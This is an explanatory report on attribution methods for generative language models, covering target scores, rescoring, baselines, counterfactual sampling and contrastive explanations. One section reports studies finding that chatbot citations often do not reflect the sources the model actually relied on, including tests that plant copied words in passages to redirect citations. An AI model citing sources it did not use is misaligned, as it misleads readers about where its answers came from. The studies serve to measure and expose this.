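# Attribution methods for explaining the outputs of generative sequence models

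## What does it mean to credit part of an input for a model's output?

An attribution method assigns each part of a machine-learning model's input a number, called its attribution, for how much that part contributed to a given output. A part can be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as a document. Researchers first built such methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories, and later extended them to generative sequence models, which produce text or other sequences piece by piece.

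Large language models are the main case. Someone who has a chatbot summarize five news articles may want to know which article a sentence in the summary came from. A developer whose model has stated something false may want to know whether a document in the prompt caused the error. Both want to divide credit or blame among the parts of an input, and the result depends a good deal on what it means for a part to contribute to the output.

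### How a language model produces a response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on attribution, splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens. "Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty", "Krab" becomes "Kr" and "ab", and the question mark is its own token.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. It exponentiates each logit u and divides by the total:

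p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σᵥ exp(u(v))

A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

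To write text autoregressively, the system picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the text may differ between runs. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as more common with large models. A sampled response is one of many the model could have produced, but its probability given the prompt is fixed, which is a reason to explain that probability.

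The chain rule of probability gives that quantity. For a prompt X and a response R made of tokens r₁ to rₙ,

p(R | X) = p(r₁ | X) × p(r₂ | X, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | X, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example the model, once it has written "all", gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. Such products shrink fast: a hundred tokens at one half each come to less than 10⁻³⁰. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and keep the numbers manageable (about −69 for those hundred tokens):

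log p(R | X) = log p(r₁ | X) + log p(r₂ | X, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | X, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is zero for a certain outcome and negative for any other. In the Krusty Krab example, the most likely first token of the reply is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, which is a probability of about 36%. Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by e, or roughly 2.7, and a gain of four nats multiplies it by about 55.

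An analyst can compute the probability of a finished response without generating it again, by feeding the model the prompt and response together and reading off the probability of each response token. A transformer, the usual design for these models, computes all of these probabilities in one forward pass. The analyst can also change the prompt, for example by deleting the second article, and recompute the probability of the same response. This is called rescoring, and the run with something deleted or replaced is called an ablation. Much of the field relies on these two operations.

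### One output or many

With a classifier, it is fairly clear what needs explaining. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one such post, the attributions put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. The attributions divided a single score, for one class, among the words of one post.

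Each step of a language model works the same way, except that the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 for GPT-5 according to Mindful Modeler. The model makes a separate prediction for each token it generates, so a six-token answer to the eight-token question about the Krusty Krab takes six predictions. A method that explains each prediction separately returns 48 attributions for the question's tokens alone.

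A further complication, central to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), is that every token the model writes is an output when it appears and an input to all later predictions. When the model predicts the sixth token, it conditions on its own first five as well as the prompt, and those five may predict the sixth better than anything in the prompt does. Whether they should receive credit depends on what the analyst wants to know, as does the choice between explaining one token, one sentence or the whole response. The analyst has to name a target score, the model quantity to divide up, before any attribution has a definite meaning. The log-probability of the response is a common choice.

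### What moved the model, and what supports the statement

People usually assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build on this habit by defining attribution relative to a baseline that represents the absence of the part. On this view, a passage contributed to a response if the response would have been less probable without it.

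Many people instead use "attribution" to mean a source that backs up a claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names still used for the two meanings. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that caused a model to produce it. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. A fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer even if no model has ever processed the sheet, and it would corroborate the same answer from any other model. Contribution depends on the particular model, because different sources may have caused two models to give the same answer.

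The difference between finding text that supports an output and finding text that led to it is clearest when a model gets something wrong. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that misreads a fact in the prompt and writes an inaccurate sentence. A search for support may find nothing, because the prompt doesn't support the sentence. A contributive method should find the passage that the model misread, which is what someone trying to fix the error needs. Contributive claims can also be tested by removing the passage. If it led to the response, the response's probability should change substantially.

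Citations that a chatbot prints beside its sentences look like contributive attributions, and readers probably take them that way. But a model can write an answer first and then attach whichever passage seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, and found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, meaning that they did not reflect what the model in fact relied on. (The "RAG" of the title is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and puts them in the prompt.)

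Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from an answer sentence into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When they inserted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

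Citations followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of answer sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. These rates are hard to compare with the earlier study's 57%, because that study used a much larger model and counted only the answers in which the planted words reappeared. The test is also indirect. It measures how easily tampering with the passages moves a citation, and Khan and Bhuyan infer from this that the original citation was poor evidence of where the answer came from. The model may really have drawn on the planted words in the doctored run, but a citation that four copied words can redirect is still a weak guide to what the model used.

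### Input and training data

A model's answer can depend on both its prompt and its training data. Worledge and colleagues at first used the word "contributive" only for training data, comparing the model with one trained without a given document. In an appendix, they extended the idea to the prompt, comparing the model's output with what it produces when a given passage is removed. This second comparison takes far less compute because it needs a forward pass rather than a training run or an approximation to one. This report covers the second kind, usually called input attribution or feature attribution, or context attribution when the parts of the input are supplied documents.

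Their warning about training data also applies to prompts. Suppose that without some document, the model would have answered "3,475,000 meters" instead of 3,475 kilometers. The probability of the original wording would change, but its meaning would be preserved. If the model had instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim would no longer follow. A target score based on log-probabilities reflects both changes, so it can credit a passage for the model's phrasing as well as for its facts.

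Training still matters when an output is attributed to the input. A model's in-weight knowledge is what it learned in training and can state unprompted. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. The two contributions are the same when the passage is the model's only source for a fact, but can differ when the fact is also in-weight knowledge.

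### The families of method

Most current methods derive from work on classifiers in 2016 and 2017. The most direct approach is to remove or replace a part of the input and measure how much the target score changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this for sentiment classifiers in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, crediting each word with the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, fits a surrogate model, usually a small linear one, to the classifier's outputs on many partly erased copies of the input and uses the surrogate's weights as the attributions.

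Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In attribution, they average what a part of the input adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and acknowledged three earlier explanation methods that had used the same idea. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates that sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the real input. Attention methods assign credit based on the weights with which a transformer mixes information from different tokens.

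These tools have needed some adapting to work with language models. In the survey *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the models' size and transformer designs. They describe adaptations of LIME and SHAP for BERT, a model that encodes text without generating it, which were applied to fake-news detection and the sentiment of tweets. Those tasks still have a single label to explain, so they avoid the problem of explaining many outputs.

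The families overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share the form of a starting value plus one number for each part that is present. They also proved that, within that form, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function as given. This function gives the target score for each set of parts that could be present, and someone has to decide how to compute it.

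Sound methods can also disagree on very small problems. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers rises from 0 to 1 when its inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, called the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

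### Three passages and one response

The same difficulty arises with text, as an invented example shows. A prompt contains a question and three passages. Passages A and B state the same fact, and passage C adds a detail that the model can use only if it also has the fact. The response gives both the fact and the detail. Rescoring the response with every combination of passages gives the value function below, in nats of log-probability gained over a prompt with no passages.

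| Passages present | Value (nats) | Probability of the response, relative to no passages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | × 1 |
| C | 0 | × 1 |
| A | 4 | × 55 |
| B | 4 | × 55 |
| A and B | 4 | × 55 |
| A and C | 6 | × 403 |
| B and C | 6 | × 403 |
| A, B and C | 6 | × 403 |

When all three passages are present, deleting either A or B alone loses nothing, because the other still states the fact. Deleting both loses all 6 nats. Deleting only C loses 2 nats, yet C by itself adds none. How much of the 6 nats should be credited to each passage?

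## Which output is being explained, and what is held fixed?

The table of three passages reflects several choices. Its values are log-probabilities of the whole response, the response is the same in every row, and only the passages can receive credit. Explaining one word of the response instead, or letting the response's earlier words share the credit, would give different attributions for the same model and prompt.

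Nguyen calls a full set of such decisions an Attribution Contract. It has five entries, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- The score is what this report calls the target score, for example a logit or a log-probability.
- The conditioning is whatever stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the model's input at its real value, but the method never removes or alters it, so it gets no credit.
- The output is the text to explain, which may be a token, a sentence or a whole response.
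- The process is the way the model generates, such as token by token from left to right.
- The eligible features are the parts that can receive credit.

The process comes with the model, and the analyst picks the other four. Nguyen offers no rule for picking them.

### Three questions about one translation

In Nguyen's example, the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model writes "Le chien est noir". The same attribution method can be applied to at least three reasonable questions about this output.

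| Question | Target score | What stays fixed | Parts that can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did "noir" come next? | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which words of the prompt explain "noir", given the words before it? | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which words of the prompt explain the translation? | log-probability of all four words | "Le chien est noir" | the prompt |

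When every earlier token can receive credit, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", because those words are good predictors of what follows. When these three words (the prefix) are held fixed, the credit moves to "black". When the whole translation is being explained, the score is a sum over all the French words, so "dog" can receive credit for "chien".

The word "dog" led the model to write "chien", which is masculine and so makes "noir" more likely than the feminine "noire". An attribution for "noir" with the prefix fixed leaves out this indirect effect of "dog", because it covers only what the prompt adds given the prefix. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a way to trace such indirect influence.

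### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarizes a document and states something that the document doesn't contain. A developer runs an attribution method on the false word, with the document and the summary so far as input, and finds most of the credit on the summary's preceding words. The developer concludes that the error came from the model's generation and not from the document. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The attributions show which tokens helped predict the next one, but the developer has read them as showing how the prompt affected the summary. The mistake could lead the developer to change how the model generates text when a passage in the document needs changing. To learn about the document's effect, the developer should hold the summary fixed up to the false word and assign credit only to the document.

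Nguyen measured how much of the attribution for a model's output falls on the model's own earlier tokens. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token, and all earlier tokens could receive attribution. On average, 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs) fell on the model's own earlier tokens, 25% on the question and 10% on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The remaining 36% fell on the template tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Much of that share was on the first token, which tends to receive a lot of attribution although it carries no content.

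So even in very short answers, the model's own words outweighed the question. But they took less than a third of the total, a far less lopsided result than in the summary scenario. Their share might be larger in longer responses, which contain more earlier text, but Nguyen did not test those. Integrated Gradients is also numerically unreliable on this model, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the broad pattern.

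Computing attributions for all tokens and then ignoring those on the prefix doesn't avoid the fallacy, because fixing the prefix also changes the ranking of the prompt tokens. Integrated Gradients partly erases an eligible prefix along most of its path, so it mostly measures the prompt's effect in the presence of a partly erased prefix. Fixing the prefix keeps it intact along the whole path. Nguyen compared the two rankings of prompt tokens by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.63, and on average the two lists of the top five tokens shared fewer than three.

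### Logit, log-probability or probability

The choice of score looks like a technicality, but it had at least as large an effect. Nguyen kept the model, the method and the explained token the same and changed only the quantity to divide up:

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
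| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prefix eligible and prefix fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A logit differs from the other two because it ignores the competition. If deleting a word lowers every logit in the vocabulary by 2, the logit of the explained token falls by 2 while its probability doesn't move. The gradients, written ∇, differ in the same way. For a token w with logit u(w) and probability p(w),

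∇ log p(w) = ∇u(w) − Σᵥ p(v) ∇u(v)

∇ p(w) = p(w) × ∇ log p(w)

The log-probability subtracts the average gradient of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so an input that raises every logit equally gets no credit.

The low agreement between log-probability and probability is more surprising, since the higher a token's probability, the higher its log-probability. At any single point, their gradients differ only by the factor p(w), which can't change a ranking. But p(w) changes along the path of Integrated Gradients, so the probability version gives most weight to the stretches where the token is already likely. The rankings can also differ whenever a method averages over several situations. A word that raises a probability from 1% to 2% in one ablation adds as much probability as a word that raises it from 50% to 51%, but it adds about 35 times as much log-probability. Leave-one-out,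 which credits a part with the change when it alone is removed, always ranks the parts the same way under both measures because all its comparisons start from the same full prompt.

This choice is often a software default. *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for the widely used attribution library Captum, lists log-probability as the default for ablation-based methods and probability as the alternative. The score doesn't have to concern a particular token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies one gradient method to a token's logit, to the whole distribution over next tokens, and to the model's confidence, meaning how sharply peaked that distribution is. Only a score for confidence or for the whole distribution would reliably detect a prompt word that makes the model much less confident without favoring any particular continuation.

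### The same response or a new one

When the output is a whole response, the analyst can rescore it under the changed prompt, or have the model generate a new response to that prompt and compare it with the original. Nguyen recommends rescoring for questions about a given response, because regeneration shows what the model would have written instead.

*TokenSHAP* (2024) is an example of regeneration. It runs the model on many subsets of the prompt's tokens and converts each response into word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. The value function is the similarity between these counts and those of the original response. A token's attribution is based on how much including it raises that similarity. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works on commercial systems that don't reveal probabilities.

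The weakness of comparing a new response with the original is the similarity measure. If the original gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers and the new response says 3,745 in an otherwise identical sentence, the word counts barely change although the claim is now false. A correct paraphrase, meanwhile, may share few words with the original. Rescoring the original response also mixes changes of wording with changes of fact, and it doesn't show what the model would have said instead.

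Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared rescoring with several similarity measures on news summaries and question answering. Rescoring ranked the parts of the input clearly differently from all the similarity measures. To test the rankings on a summarization model, they deleted the top-ranked text and measured the effect using log-probability and two similarity measures. Rescoring did well on all three, so they recommend it wherever log-probabilities are available. Of the similarity measures, BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, came closest to rescoring.

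They also showed highlighted articles to 88 machine-learning practitioners, and significantly more of them thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better. This is weak evidence against rescoring, because the participants could see which highlights looked sensible but not what the model had relied on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the result as one about perception. The models were also small or old by current standards.

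Regeneration has a further problem when the model samples its text, because the response can change even if the prompt doesn't. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this affects Shapley values, which should add up to the difference between the full prompt's value and the empty prompt's. The calculation adds each partial prompt's value in some places and subtracts it in others, and these terms cancel. If the model writes a new response each time, the terms no longer match and the total is wrong. Naudot and colleagues restore the correct total by generating one response for each partial prompt and reusing it throughout, although each attribution still depends on which response the model happened to produce. Averaging over several responses would reduce this dependence but require more computation.

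### Regenerating with the same noise

A more refined approach is to regenerate the text using the same random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with a sampling procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the sampler draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, but all the randomness comes from the added numbers. An analyst can save these numbers, change the input and run the model again with them, so that any difference in the text comes from the change.

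To keep the sampling randomness fixed when the text is edited, Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random-number generator at every position. Reusing the seed isn't enough, because an edit can change the number of tokens left to generate, and the random numbers then no longer match the same positions in the text.

In their illustration, a model says that its favorite color is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. With new noise, it thanks the user for asking, but with the original noise, it writes "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the form of the first answer. In a test with 2,000 user prompts and two models of about 8 billion parameters, they replaced a random token and regenerated the rest. The continuations stayed closer to the original text with the original noise than with new noise.

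If a sampler has counterfactual stability, rerunning it with the same noise can change the chosen token only to one whose probability has grown relative to the original token's. For example, if it chose token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will choose A again when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

Other samplers lack this property, even if they produce each token with the same probability as a Gumbel sampler. Suppose that tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a sampler lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token at a random point. The point 0.55 gives B. If the probabilities change to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, the same point gives A, although B's probability has grown by a larger factor than A's. A Gumbel sampler that had chosen B would still choose it with the same noise. So what the model "would have written" depends on how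 the sampler turns noise into tokens as well as on the model's probabilities.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make this point too in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and defend the Gumbel version as simple and long used in research on decision-making. They also show that if nobody saved the noise, one can draw random numbers that would have led the model to write the finished text, and use those for the new run.

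Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that keeping the noise favors the original tokens even when their meaning has changed. In their example, a model plays a text adventure and picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. The altered story has a lion, and option 2 is now to face it. The saved noise pushes the model toward "2" again, which is now the reckless choice, although its original choice was cautious. They propose keeping the meaning of the action fixed (here, caution) and then finding an option that fits it. This helps when someone can say which feature of the response matters, but choosing that feature is one more decision for the analyst.

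None of these three studies used fixed noise to divide credit among the parts of a prompt. Chatzi and colleagues mention a use similar to feature attribution, but only as a possibility. Their method would remove one source of random variation when text is regenerated, but an analyst would still need a way to score how much the new text differs from the old.

### Why this word and not that one

An analyst can explain a response the model wrote or supply one it never gave. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that accept either kind, so the analyst can compare what the model wrote with what it might have written.

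Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave the model GPT-2 the opening "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods usually give most credit to the token just before the predicted word, in this case "from". That is correct as far as it goes, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" would fit there as well. Yin and Neubig therefore explained the model's preference for a target word t over an alternative f, called the foil. For ablations, the credit for part i of a prompt x is

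[u(t | x) − u(t | x without i)] − [u(f | x) − u(f | x without i)]

The credit went to "dog" when the foil was "crying" and to "stop" when it was "walking". A word like "from", which supports the target and the foil about equally, mostly cancels out. The choice between logits and log-probabilities makes no difference, because u(t) − u(f) equals log(p(t) / p(f)), which doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

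To check attributions against known answers, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good attribution should rank it high. Contrastive attributions generally identified such words better than ordinary attributions, which did not always do better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Their accuracy was higher with contrastive attributions than with ordinary ones, rising from 64.0% to 65.6% for a gradient method and from 63.1% to 64.6% for ablations.

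Foils are harder to find for real errors than for grammar exercises. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would have led to a correct result. They also required the model to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. They found such a pair for 41% of the mathematics failures and for 17% to 21% of the failures on the other tests.

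For most of the usable pairs outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues judged that the attributions to the input showed what had gone wrong. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, and the smallest model wrote one where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma in that model, but clearly did in a larger one. Many mathematics errors remained unexplained. One model wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41 for the twentieth power of 1.0175, and no word in the prompt accounts for the arithmetic error. Some errors also build up over many steps, which a contrast between two tokens is poorly suited to explain.

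### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a response that is wholly or partly blank, or otherwise noisy, and refine it over a series of steps, often filling in many positions out of order, so there is no next token to explain. Nguyen distinguishes three questions about such a model when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": what shaped the half-finished text at a given step, which step contributed most to the choice of "Paris", and which words of the prompt led to the final answer. Deleting words can't test credit assigned to steps, so the analyst has to disturb a step and run the rest of the process. Rescoring a finished response also takes more computation, since it involves the whole series of steps.

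*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses a version of Integrated Gradients. At each step, the method holds the text generated so far fixed, compares the model's state with and without the prompt, and attributes the change in that text's log-probability to the prompt's tokens. The explained output therefore grows during generation, and at the earliest steps there may be no text to explain. The method can also explain a supplied, fixed response or the contrast between two responses.

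In one experiment, the model had to follow a chain of stated facts to choose between two answers. Credit was concentrated on the right chain about as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, which suggests it had found the relevant facts but misused them. Aswal and Hudelot treat such findings, which come from a single model with 355 million parameters, as hypotheses to test more directly.

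## What should stand in for a part that is removed?

Deleting one of three passages leaves a prompt that someone might have written, so it is fairly clear what "absent" means for a passage. It is less clear for a single word. Suppose a model continues "The film was not bad, so I" with "stayed", and an analyst wants to know how much "not" contributed. Deleting it reverses the meaning of the prompt, so the analyst ends up comparing a decent film with a bad one, when they may have wanted to compare knowing something about the film with knowing nothing.

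The model has to receive some input, so every ablation compares the real word with a replacement, called the baseline. The choice of baseline changes what the ablation measures.

| Baseline | What the model receives | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was bad, so I" | What if the user had left the word out? |
| Padding or mask token | a placeholder where "not" was | What if a word stood there but was illegible? |
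| Zero embedding | a row of zeros in place of the numbers for "not" | What does the word add, compared with a vector of zeros? |
| Bounded noise | the numbers for "not", slightly disturbed | How much does blurring the word weaken the output? |
| A plausible word | "The film was really bad, so I" | What if the user had written "really"? |
| Counterfactual distribution | many versions, with "really", "so", "not" and others | What does the word add to what one would expect there? |

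### What each baseline distorts

Deleting a word shortens the text, moves every later word one position earlier, and can break the grammar. Without "film", the prompt reads "The was not bad, so I", and "stayed" may become less probable because the sentence is garbled, regardless of what "film" contributed. But deletion works with any model that accepts text, and deleting whole sentences or passages does much less damage than deleting single words.

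A placeholder keeps the text's length and the positions of the other tokens, but the model may not have learned to process it. Padding tokens, for example, exist to make the texts in a batch equally long, and software normally hides them from the model. For models that have no padding token, *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) describes using a reserved token or the token for unknown words instead, and leaving padding out of the training loss. Training this way does little to teach a model what padding means in the middle of a sentence.

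An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Setting a removed token's embedding to zero also preserves the sequence's length and the positions of the other tokens, and it suits gradient methods, which need a numerical starting point. But zero is neutral only in arithmetic and not for the model, which was trained on the embeddings of real tokens, and these are not normally all zeros.

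Replacing the removed word with a plausible one, usually suggested by a second language model, keeps the sentence grammatical and similar to ordinary text. ReAGent, covered in the next section, uses such replacements. But the new word has its own meaning, so if "really" replaces "not", the score for "not" partly reflects the effect of "really".

Averaging over a counterfactual distribution makes the result less dependent on any one replacement, but it takes more runs and the result still depends on the distribution chosen. Suppose "stayed" has a probability of 20% after "not" and 5% after "really". The likelihood contrast between the two is log(0.20 / 0.05), or about 1.4 nats. If the distribution gives "not" a 30% chance and spreads the rest over words that act like "really", the average probability of "stayed" is 9.5% and the contrast falls to 0.74 nats. The attribution to "not" is smaller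 because the rest of the sentence already made "not" fairly likely.

### Noise small enough to keep the answer

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, disturb words instead of removing them, in order to keep the input familiar to the model. Their method draws a random vector n as long as an embedding, with each entry from a standard bell curve. For each token i, a binary search looks for the largest factor kᵢ at which adding kᵢ × n to the token's embedding leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. The smallest of these factors, k, then sets the noise level for all tokens. The attribution of token i is the resulting loss of probability for the predicted token:

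s(i) = p(X) − p(X with k × n added to token i)

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use ten noise vectors in Noiser for more consistent results. In tests on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Noiser's average faithfulness score was higher than those of nine other methods in all three tasks. On short factual completions, it averaged 1.81 and the next-best method averaged 0.59, on a logarithmic scale where random attributions score 0. But the test corrupts embeddings in proportion to the attributions, which may favor Noiser because it uses a similar disturbance. The researchers also asked a larger model to guess the completion from the half of the words with the highest attributions. The model succeeded for 45% of the examples with Noiser and 51% with occlusion, a form of leave-one-out.

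The size of the noise clearly matters, because unscaled noise averaged only 1.09. The search for k may matter less, since dividing the noise by its expected length, which needs no search, averaged 1.72 and beat the searched value on both Gemma models.

It is less clear that small noise solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the noised input is familiar to the model, and adding a little noise to a word such as "not" leaves most of its meaning in place. Noiser measures how easily small changes to the real input alter the output, which may be quite different from what the model would do without the word.

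### Unfamiliar inputs

An ablation can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, and the attribution will include that change in the removed part's contribution.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study cases where removing parts of an input pushes a model toward particular answers. One image classifier correctly found a tumor in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumor visible. They measure the bias by how much the overall frequency of each answer changes between intact and ablated inputs. They also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, replacing words with a made-up placeholder.

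They found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. Leave-one-out should therefore be affected least. Shapley values and surrogate models are more susceptible because they rely on many ablations that remove a large share of the parts.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b, fitted so that the corrected answers on ablated inputs match the model's own answers on the intact ones. That is an odd target for attribution, since removing a decisive word ought to change the answer. The problem is limited because one formula serves all inputs with the same fraction removed, so it mostly cancels a general bias toward some answers. The method suits multiple choice better than free text, because with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens W would have 40 billion entries. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a much smaller diagonal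 version for problems with many classes.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 baselines, including noise, solid colors and shuffled pixels, on image classifiers. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training distribution. The paper measured the information removed by how far the logits fell, and the distance from the training distribution by how far the model's internal representation of the altered image was from that of the nearest training image.

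Most of the baselines did not work as blank inputs. When Picard and colleagues replaced the entire image with one, the model usually still predicted some class with confidence. They got a better compromise by optimizing an image until the activity in the model's second-to-last layer was close to zero. The resulting image varied greatly between models, so there may be no single image that works as a blank for all of them.

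This trade-off probably applies to text too when an ablation removes single words or many scattered ones. Replacing "not" with a placeholder erases its content but looks strange, while replacing it with "really" looks normal but adds content. The bias also grows with the share removed, which supports this, though Sridhar and colleagues didn't measure the trade-off itself. The trade-off should be much weaker when an ablation removes whole sentences or passages, because a text, unlike an image, can get shorter. A prompt with four news articles is as ordinary as one with five, unless one of the remaining articles refers to the missing one.

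### Independent or conditional replacement

An analyst who draws replacements at random has to decide whether they should fit the remaining text. Independent replacement ignores the remaining text, and conditional replacement draws only what plausibly goes with it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the two versions interventional and observational, and write the value functions as

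independent: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]

Here S is the set of parts that are present, f is the model's output, E is an average over replacements for the other parts, and "do" means that these replacements do not depend on the parts in S.

The two can disagree completely about words that usually occur together. Imagine a model that completes "She moved to Hong Kong, which is in" with "Asia", and that looks only at "Kong". That word adds 4 nats to the log-probability of "Asia", and "Hong" adds nothing. Conditional replacement will nearly always put "Kong" back after "Hong", which gives roughly these values:

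| Words kept | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Hong" | 0 | 4 |
| "Kong" | 4 | 4 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

With independent replacement, "Kong" gets all 4 nats under both leave-one-out and Shapley values. With conditional replacement, Shapley values give each word 2 nats, although the model ignores one of them, and leave-one-out gives both words zero because each can be guessed from the other.

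Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with features the model used, whereas independent replacement gave it no credit.

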